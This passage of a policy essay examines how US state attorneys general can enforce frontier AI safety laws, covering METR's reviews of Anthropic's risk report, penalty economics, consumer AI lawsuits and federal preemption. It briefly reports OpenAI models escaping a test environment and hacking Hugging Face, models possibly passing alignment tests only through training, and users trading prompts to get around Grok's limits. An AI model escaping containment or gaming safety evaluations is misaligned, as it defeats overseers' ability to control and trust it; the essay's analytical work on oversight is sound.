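METR has probably come closest to doing the checking that the critics want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument takes up more than 60 pages and has eight main claims, several with subclaims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide. Another is that the company's training methods are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced widespread misalignment without anyone noticing. These are judgments about probability, which a lawyer can't confirm from a company's emails.

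In October 2026, three METR researchers examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

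Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Someone in an attorney general's office who read only the public version could have formed too favorable an impression of the monitoring.

Between August and October, METR also studied in more depth how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. California's Department of Justice expects to pay computer science experts $500 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, METR's roughly 1,100 hours of work would cost $550,000 to $1.1 million, or two to four times the department's $250,000 consulting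 budget for SB 53. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and a state might ask a narrower question, such as whether a promised test took place, but METR's study covered only one question about one company.

Access did not settle every question either. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Duties in safety frameworks often depend on such thresholds. An attorney general has to show that a violation is more likely than not, which is a higher standard than "plausible".

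The AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone can do this checking properly yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardized safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on the test. If Cotra is right, hiring more technologists would help a state less than it might hope, because they would have no accepted standard to apply.

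Unlike METR, a state attorney general can use an investigative subpoena to get documents without the company's consent, and could hire outside evaluators to read them. Anthropic chose what to show METR and could redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Before issuing a subpoena, an attorney general would need a reason to open an investigation and some idea of which documents to demand.

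### More laws for the same offices

The critics' argument gets stronger as legislatures pass more present-harm laws, such as the two that take effect in Colorado in January 2027. Violations of these laws will have identifiable victims, who can often supply evidence themselves. A manager with one free lawyer would find it hard to justify assigning that lawyer to a possibly neglected safety framework instead of a harmed teenager's case.

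California's eight positions for SB 53 make it somewhat less likely that frontier duties will go unmonitored, as long as the department keeps those staff on SB 53 work. The budget documents describe what the positions are for, but the department could still move the lawyers to an urgent case elsewhere in the division.

### The expected penalty

Economists who study law enforcement often compare the cost of obeying a rule with the penalty a violator can expect. For a company that cares only about money, breaking the rule pays if:

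*p* × *n* × *F* < *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the state detects and proves the breach, *n* is the number of violations a court counts, *F* is the penalty for each, and *C* is the cost of complying. Under SB 53, *F* is at most $1 million.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, roughly the rate Gallagher gave for Anthropic in early 2026. It would earn $1 million about every 26 minutes. Its framework requires a test that would delay a new model by two weeks, and it expects the model to raise its revenue by 1 percent, or $200 million a year. The delay would cost about $7.7 million in lost revenue. The table shows the expected penalty for skipping the test, assuming the maximum penalty for each violation.

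| Chance that the state detects and proves the breach | One violation | Ten violations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 25 percent | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| 100 percent | $1 million | $10 million |

If a court counts one violation, skipping the test is more profitable even when punishment is certain. If it counts ten, running the test is more profitable only when the chance of detection and proof is above 77 percent. The revenue gain, the delay and the number of violations are assumptions, but with a $1 million maximum, the penalty is smaller than what a company would gain by skipping almost any costly safety measure.

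A small chance of a penalty can be enough to enforce duties that cost little. If an incident report takes $20,000 of staff time to prepare, a 2 percent chance of a $1 million penalty is enough to make reporting worthwhile. On this reasoning, even a poorly monitored law should get companies to publish documents and fill in forms, but it would do much less to make them hold back a product.

Besides penalties, a company may lose customers, employees and investors if a breach becomes public. If *q* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the resulting loss, the company should compare *C* with *p* × *n* × *F* + *q* × *L*. Exposure can be much more likely than a penalty, because a newspaper doesn't have to prove its story in court. Gallagher put OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. A 0.1 percent fall would cost its owners $730 million. A 5 percent chance of that fall is an expected loss of $36.5 million,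 nearly five times the cost of the delay in the example.

That result depends on customers and investors, who may not care much about safety promises. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the company risked only its reputation.

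Investors can add legal pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Under federal securities law, shareholders can sue over materially false statements in a company's offering documents without waiting for a state to act, and their losses could be far more than $1 million. A company that tells investors it follows its safety framework therefore has a stronger reason to follow it. But investors would have to show that the statement was false and important to them, and they too would first have to find out about the breach.

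Liability can also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic had a detailed voluntary safety policy when SB 53 passed, but it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner and expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because its requirements are easy to meet. Calvin objected that it contained no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Better monitoring would not solve this problem, because catching breaches achieves little when the document commits the company to very little.

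### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best reply to the critics is that the state doesn't have to do the monitoring alone. SB 53 requires developers to publish their commitments, so journalists, researchers, rival companies and employees can check whether the developers keep them, at no cost to the state. The Midas Project tried this within weeks of the law taking effect.

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026 (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken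 SB 53.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for *Fortune* on February 10. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in substitute tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

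Calvin replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

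The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office appears to have made no later public statement about the complaint, though it may have acted without announcing it.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a follow-up for *Fortune*, Nolan (2026) quoted Johnston as saying that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now." The incident involved newer models, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI was right about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but it weakens the company's narrower reading of its framework as a defense for later releases.

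### What outsiders can and can't check

In the Codex case, outsiders used only the published framework and the system card to find a possible violation, and they brought it to the attorney general's attention within five days of the release. This weakens the claim that nobody will notice when a developer departs from its commitments.

But *p* is the chance of detecting a breach multiplied by the chance of then proving it, so detection alone is not enough. The Midas Project could read the framework as well as any state lawyer, but it could not see the substitute tests or the internal experts' reasoning, where much of the evidence about long-range autonomy would be. The attorney general can demand both the tests and the reasoning.

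The group ran into the same limit with Google. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the score on one reasoning benchmark rose to 84.6 percent, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that the public had already been using this new model, but a watchdog group can't make Google say whether that's true.

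Rival developers have the technical knowledge to spot a weak safety claim and a commercial motive to point it out. But they may hesitate, because every large developer has its own framework that a competitor could criticize just as harshly. Independent evaluators don't face that risk, and they can sometimes get a company to correct itself. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

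Outside monitors can learn much of what companies don't publish only from employees. A whistleblower can tell the attorney general which test a company skipped and who decided to skip it, which would spare the office months of searching. Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear protections for whistleblowers and legal safe harbors for outside evaluators. But SB 53 protects only some employees, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. An engineer in New York who notices a false statement in a confidential risk summary would have to rely on other laws for protection, and journalists and watchdogs can't catch the error themselves because they can't see the summary.

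## The case that ordinary consumer cases build the skill needed later

Attorneys general have had to learn about an unfamiliar technology before. In the 1990s they began acting against companies over spam, spyware and missing privacy policies, relying mainly on the general consumer-protection statutes they now use against AI companies. Twenty years later, several offices had privacy units, computer labs and lawyers who specialized in data cases. Optimists about frontier enforcement expect that cases about chatbots and lending models will similarly teach an office how to investigate AI companies, and that the office will still have those skills when a developer breaks its own safety framework.

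*The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron 2016) was the first in-depth study of how the offices learned privacy enforcement. Danielle Citron, a law professor, sent public-records requests around the country and received relevant material from 42 states and one territory. She also interviewed four current or former attorneys general and career staff from 13 states, asking how they ran investigations and whether they had technical experts.

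Citron found that fourteen states led the work and that another 27 had joined at least one of their multistate investigations in the previous five years. Some of the leading offices employed technologists, and Vermont kept a computer science professor on retainer. A multistate settlement with the retailer TJX funded privacy training for 44 lawyers from different offices. Citron concluded that attorneys general could move faster than federal agencies because they had less bureaucracy and no fellow commissioners to persuade.

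These findings rest heavily on what the offices released and what their staff said, and officials have reasons to describe their work favorably. The findings also concern privacy, so they apply to frontier AI only by analogy. Connecticut's William Tong sees AI as a continuation of his consumer work, calling harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time," according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

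An office could use what it gains from ordinary consumer cases in a frontier case: legal theories, practice with subpoenas, knowledge of how AI companies keep records, technologists, working relations with other states, and settlements that require a company to keep reporting. The evidence from AI cases so far is stronger for some of these than for others.

### Legal theories

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026. Its product, Character.AI, lets people create and talk to chatbots with distinct personalities. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the suit as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. Coleman alleged that the product "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends,'" according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney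 general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). He asked the court to bar the company from unfair and misleading practices.

Coleman sued under both the state's old consumer-protection statute and a privacy law that had taken effect about a week earlier, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. Other states can adapt his theory that a company acts unfairly when it designs a chatbot to seem human and gives children too little protection from it. By May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) was advising companies with chatbots to reassess their legal risks.

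Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made some similar claims when he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. According to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026), Florida alleged that ChatGPT collected minors' data without meaningful parental oversight and caused behavioral addiction and cognitive harm. It also alleged that OpenAI had played down dangerous errors. In late September, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors. He also asked it to stop the company from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported. That request was part of the June case, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). Florida has no frontier law, so Uthmeier was using a consumer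 case to try to control how a frontier developer builds its models.

These theories have had little testing in court. A federal judge sent Florida's case against OpenAI back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling helps other states that want to keep their consumer claims in their own courts, but it didn't decide whether OpenAI broke the law. Neither Florida nor Kentucky appears to have won a ruling that a chatbot was unfair or deceptive.

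Politics also affects which legal theories attorneys general develop. Citron wrote that they tend to have ambitions for higher office, and Kamala Harris, one of the attorneys general she interviewed, later became vice president. A case about a child and a chatbot is easier to explain to voters than one about a missing evaluation, so an office that follows voters' concerns could become very good at child-safety cases without learning much about frontier models.

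Citron would reply that the same incentive led attorneys general to take up privacy, because their constituents were worried about it. Florida's request also shows that an elected official may see some advantage in challenging frontier development itself. Still, asking for third-party guardrails is much easier than writing an order that specifies them and lets a judge check them.

### Knowing which records to demand

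Massachusetts's settlement with the student lender Earnest, announced in July 2025, shows most clearly what an attorney general's office can learn from a company's records. Earnest used AI models to help decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes the three stages of the process, the information that affected an applicant's score, and the rules that rejected people before they could submit a full application.

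Until 2017, the model's inputs included the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate among people who attended a particular college. The state alleged that this input was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. It also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card and had failed to test its models for unequal effects on different groups. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million.

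Much of the supporting detail came from ordinary office records. Internal chats showed that staff worried about colleagues misapplying score adjustments. When employees rejected an applicant, they picked the reasons from a drop-down menu, but versions of the menu left out some of the factors the models used. Employees then chose a different reason, so the applicant received an inaccurate explanation. A lawyer who has worked on a case like this knows to ask the next AI company how its staff use a model's output, as well as how the model works.

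Earnest's own policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending policy. The state alleged that the officer never received one. To establish this, investigators had to find the requirement, identify the record that following it would have produced, and show that the record did not exist. An attorney general could use the same method to show that a frontier developer skipped a test its framework requires.

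The comparison has limits. Lenders work under detailed federal rules, and their regulators have decades of experience checking compliance. A frontier developer may store its evaluation results in research code, chat channels and internal tools that a consumer lawyer has never seen. A lawyer who had worked on the Earnest case would know to look for those records but would still need someone to explain them.

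### Technical tests and technical staff

Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, faced a more statistical question when he investigated Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes. Pieces provided its software to at least four Texas hospitals, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact.

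To assess a claim like that, an office has to find out what the company counts as severe, who checked the summaries and how many they checked. Suppose the rate is per summary. If it were really below 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding even one severe error in a random sample of 1,000 summaries would be less than 1 percent. A doctor who found two severe errors in such a sample would have strong evidence against the company's claim. To confirm the claim with 95 percent confidence, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

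This knowledge is useful to an enforcer because a state that sues over a false safety claim only has to disprove the claim. The same would be true if a frontier developer claimed that its filters blocked nearly all requests for help with biological weapons.

Texas settled with Pieces without having to prove its case in court. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reported that the two sides announced the settlement on September 18, 2024. The attorney general's office said its investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate," according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. It maintained that its error rate was accurate, Healthcare Dive reported.

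Settlements like this one weaken the argument that enforcement builds skill. If a company settles before anyone has to defend a technical finding, the office doesn't learn whether its analysis would have held up against an opposing expert. Other states learn even less, because they can't work out how to test a medical AI from the phrase "likely inaccurate." The people who did the work may still have learned a lot, and they can share some of it privately. A settlement can also give other states more detail. Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest contains pages of specific allegations, although the company admitted none of them.

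Investigations of Grok, xAI's chatbot, raised the different technical problem of whether a safeguard works everywhere people can use the model. Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, and people soon used them to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. Bonta opened an investigation in January 2026 and sent a letter on January 16 demanding that xAI stop (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). In February, he told Reuters that his office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. California does not appear to have announced an outcome.

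Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies over Grok on November 23, 2026. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Virginia's allegations. The state cited a line in Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model's behavior, that tells it to "assume good intent." It alleged that X's January statements about new restrictions were misleading because people could still make sexual images through a separate app and website. It also alleged that the companies were slow to respond when users traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits.

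Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had a similar gap because they did not run on contractors' conversations. An investigator who has worked on the Grok lawsuits would have good reason to ask a frontier developer for a list of every way to access its model and the filters that run on each one. But those lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so they don't show that either state can find such a gap by itself.

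An office can also easily lose what it has learned when staff leave. When Maryland's attorney general Douglas Gansler left office, the head of his Internet Privacy Unit went into private practice, according to Citron. Harris's first technical consultant, Ashkan Soltani, later led the technology unit at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency. AI companies can pay lawyers and engineers far more than a state can. A former enforcer who joins one knows in detail how the office investigates, which can help the company defend itself.

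Some staff do stay. Citron mentions a Massachusetts lawyer, Sara Cable, who worked on data security under two attorneys general. Offices can also keep subpoena templates, technical notes and expert contacts after the staff who compiled them have left. No state seems to publish how often its technology lawyers and technologists leave, so outsiders can't tell how much of this knowledge survives.

### Working with other states

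States can do some of their learning together. Oregon collaborated with Virginia in filing its Grok lawsuit, although the two states' cases are separate, according to Duncan's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026).

The response to Character.AI involved many more states. Several had begun investigating after a 2024 lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, a coalition that included California, New York, Pennsylvania and Kentucky told the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. The National Association of Attorneys General provided lawyers who knew bankruptcy law.

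The coalition used evidence from Kentucky's earlier complaint that the company had more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million whose users had given an age under 18. The states argued that the data probably listed many other children as adults, because the company had not checked ages adequately. They also argued that removing names from chat histories might not protect people, since the conversations could contain enough about someone's job, home and location to identify them.

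By November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had joined the opposition to the sale of users' data, Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company planned to auction the chats on December 1, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

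One state's evidence was useful to dozens of others, but the coalition had not been very effective before the bankruptcy. The states had negotiated with Character Technologies without reaching an agreement, and only Kentucky's attorney general had sued. Fewer states could readily join a frontier case, because only three have frontier laws. Attorneys general elsewhere would mainly have to bring claims under their consumer-protection statutes.

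### Settlements that require reports

Some settlements give a state information that it would otherwise need a new investigation to get. Under its agreement with Massachusetts, Earnest must:

- test its lending models every year for compliance with fair-lending rules;
- keep an inventory of those models, with the training data, the settings in use and the test results for each one;
- appoint a team to oversee its algorithms, and let employees raise concerns with that team without repercussions;
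- review its own compliance, report the results to the attorney general, and then send annual reports for three years;
- provide underlying data about Massachusetts customers when the state reasonably asks for it.

These duties look a lot like those in the frontier laws, though Massachusetts imposed them under a general consumer-protection statute. The attorney general's staff should also learn from the reports what good and bad records look like, if they have time to read them.

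Settlements can affect companies that never signed them. *Settling Data Protection Law* (Dishman, 2021) describes how changes the FTC negotiates with individual companies become "de facto regulations" by shaping business practices nationwide. It examines multistate settlements as a similar way of making national policy. If an attorney general got a frontier developer to agree to keep an inventory of its safety tests, other developers might start keeping one before anybody investigated them.

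Some settlements demand less. Mondaq's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* reports that Pieces had to disclose its accuracy measures clearly. That disclosure tells customers more but gives the state much less than Earnest's annual reports do. Citron criticized attorneys general for relying too much on weak informal agreements. Voluntary changes are weaker still. Character.AI stopped letting users it identified as minors have open-ended chats, but the states warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse this.

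### From deception to dangerous capabilities

Proving that a company misled its customers is different from judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Massachusetts could examine loans Earnest had already made, and Texas could examine summaries Pieces had already produced. An attorney general may have nothing comparable to examine when nobody has used a dangerous capability.

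States had federal help in developing their technical knowledge about privacy. Steven Ruckman, the former head of Maryland's privacy unit, told Citron that the FTC was the "mother ship" on data security because states would find its technical knowledge hard to reproduce. Their experience with privacy is therefore weaker evidence that they can learn to evaluate frontier AI models alone.

Supporters of the optimistic view can reply that frontier laws often don't require a state to judge how dangerous a model is. If an attorney general can show that a promised test never took place, they don't have to prove what the test would have found. The Earnest investigation is good preparation for a case like that.

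Ordinary consumer cases are poor preparation for a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which a state would need someone to judge whether OpenAI's substitute tests measured the right thing. An experienced consumer lawyer could obtain the tests, find an independent evaluator and question OpenAI's experts, but the evaluator would have to answer the technical question. Consumer cases therefore probably build most of the skill needed to prove that a company skipped a test or made a false statement, but only a small part of what is needed to challenge a bad evaluation.

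### What the first frontier cases should look like

If consumer cases build the skill, the same people and methods should appear in the first frontier cases. Overlap in staff is fairly easy to check, because lawyers sign the complaints they file and some offices name the rest of the team. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, for example, credited two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator when it announced the Earnest settlement. Similar lists in California, New York and Illinois would show whether staff move from consumer AI cases to frontier ones.

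If earlier consumer cases taught a state the skills it needs for AI cases, it should ask for specific test logs and safeguard records, compare them with the developer's promises, and use its technologists to explain any gaps. It should also seek a settlement that requires continuing reports. A complaint that relies almost entirely on news stories and the developer's own disclosures would count against this prediction, as would a case in which outside specialists do all the technical work.

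Finding the same people on consumer and frontier cases would be weak evidence, since a small office may have nobody else to assign. A better test would be whether offices that have already handled AI cases investigate frontier developers faster, or find more that the companies had not disclosed, than offices that haven't. So few states enforce frontier laws that a proper comparison will take years. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, announced in the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), offers an early chance to check whether people and methods from earlier cases reappear.

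## The case for moving frontier oversight elsewhere

Some critics think state attorneys general are the wrong people to oversee frontier developers, however many lawyers and technologists they hire. Some want a single federal regulator, while others want licensed private auditors, supervised by the government, to examine the developers. Both groups hope to give the work to people who can tell a good safety evaluation from a bad one, a skill that ordinary consumer cases do little to teach.

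### The argument for a national regulator

METR needed about 1,100 hours to study one question about Anthropic. If California, New York and Illinois each wanted its own study, they would compete for the same few evaluators and pay for much the same work three times. A federal agency could commission the study once. It could also offer its experts a steady supply of work on frontier AI, which a single state would struggle to do.

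A federal agency would also have better access to classified information, which an evaluator may need to judge whether a model gives expert-level help with a nuclear or biological weapon. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, already chairs the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. But classified information would make little difference in a case about whether a developer ran a promised test, because the evidence would be in the company's own records. Secrecy also makes the overseer harder to check. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new federal process for advanced AI remained confidential.

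On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for AI that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The administration wanted this standard to replace state laws and help the country "win the AI race," according to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026). The technology trade group CCIA also wants one national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

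Frontier developers currently have less reason to worry about fifty sets of rules than companies that sell hiring software nationwide, because only three states have comprehensive frontier laws and those laws use essentially the same definitions. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours of suspecting it will normally meet all three states' deadlines. Illinois's annual audit adds a real burden but doesn't conflict with the other two laws. The case for moving oversight elsewhere will get stronger if more states pass frontier laws with different definitions.

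The White House framework also omits the regulator that the expertise argument depends on. It promotes innovation "without new regulatory bodies," according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary in a policy database. Congress could therefore follow the framework and displace the state laws without giving any agency the job of hiring the experts.

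### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not preempted the state frontier laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and an agency can override one only if Congress has given it that power.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force with a single job, suing to overturn states' AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order binds federal agencies, but a state law stays in force unless a judge blocks it. (The Justice Department formed another AI task force in November, but that one coordinates the department's own criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).)

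In July, the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted on November 29 that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had come from an order, a framework and a proposed statement, "none of them a statute."

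Federal pressure can still change what states do. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state Senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its original act while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court, though the state had already amended the law and had other reasons to reconsider it.

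Congress has come only slightly closer to acting. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. An AI safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

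Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law. This would have made the programs harder for a later administration to abolish. It would not have funded technical staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards center, the obvious place for federal evaluators, because Congress has to appropriate that money separately.

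Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the state frontier laws, so the bill's effect would depend largely on whether courts read "new" to include duties that states have already enacted. The bill exempts generally applicable laws and protections for minors, so attorneys general could keep suing over deceptive claims and harm to children even if they could no longer enforce the frontier laws.

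On November 19, Trahan called for the bill to set a floor instead. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, if a state required faster incident reports but no audits, a company could argue that the federal law was stronger overall.

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible. Trump could veto a bill that preserved stronger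 state laws.

| Federal measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Binding on federal agencies | Directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court |
| White House legislative framework | Proposal to Congress | None unless Congress acts |
| FTC policy statement | Proposal | None so far |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Would freeze state laws on AI development for three years |
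| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Would bar new state duties in three areas; Trahan now wants a floor |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |

California can therefore keep enforcing SB 53, and the New York and Illinois frontier laws are on course to take effect on January 1, 2027.

### The White House accord

The accord is the closest thing the federal government has to a safety program for frontier developers. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it with Trump on September 29, 2026. Its four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to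 companies as "police yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

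The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they settle their own standards for the audits. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A company that misses a deadline breaks no federal law, but a state might still be able to use the company's promise against it. If a company falsely advertised that an outside auditor had checked its models, an attorney general could sue under the state's consumer-protection statute. The state would have to show that the claim was likely to matter to customers, which would be easier for hospitals choosing a model for patient care than for people using a free chatbot.

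### The attorneys general's reply

Five days before the companies signed the accord, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders asking them to regulate AI immediately. They argued that recent incidents showed a potential threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison said the government already regulates products as different as aircraft and aspirin. The group also asked Congress not to preempt state AI regulation and to give attorneys general full authority to enforce the federal rules (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

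The attorneys general are asking to keep their own powers, so they are not neutral judges of who should have them. But they concede a good deal to the other side in their letter, because they want national rules and object mainly to losing their own laws and their role as enforcers.

The proposal also resembles arrangements that already work. State attorneys general can sue under the federal children's online privacy law, and they have relied on the FTC's technical knowledge in data security. In a frontier case, federal scientists could judge whether an evaluation was sound while state lawyers demanded the records and brought the suit. That would address the shortage of experts without leaving the decision to sue to one agency.

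The states also have reason to want more than one enforcer because a president trying to protect a favored company could pressure one federal agency much more easily than he could pressure attorneys general in three states, most of whom answer to their own voters. Those attorneys general have political interests too, but not all the same ones. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI standards center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

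### Dean Ball's proposal for private governance

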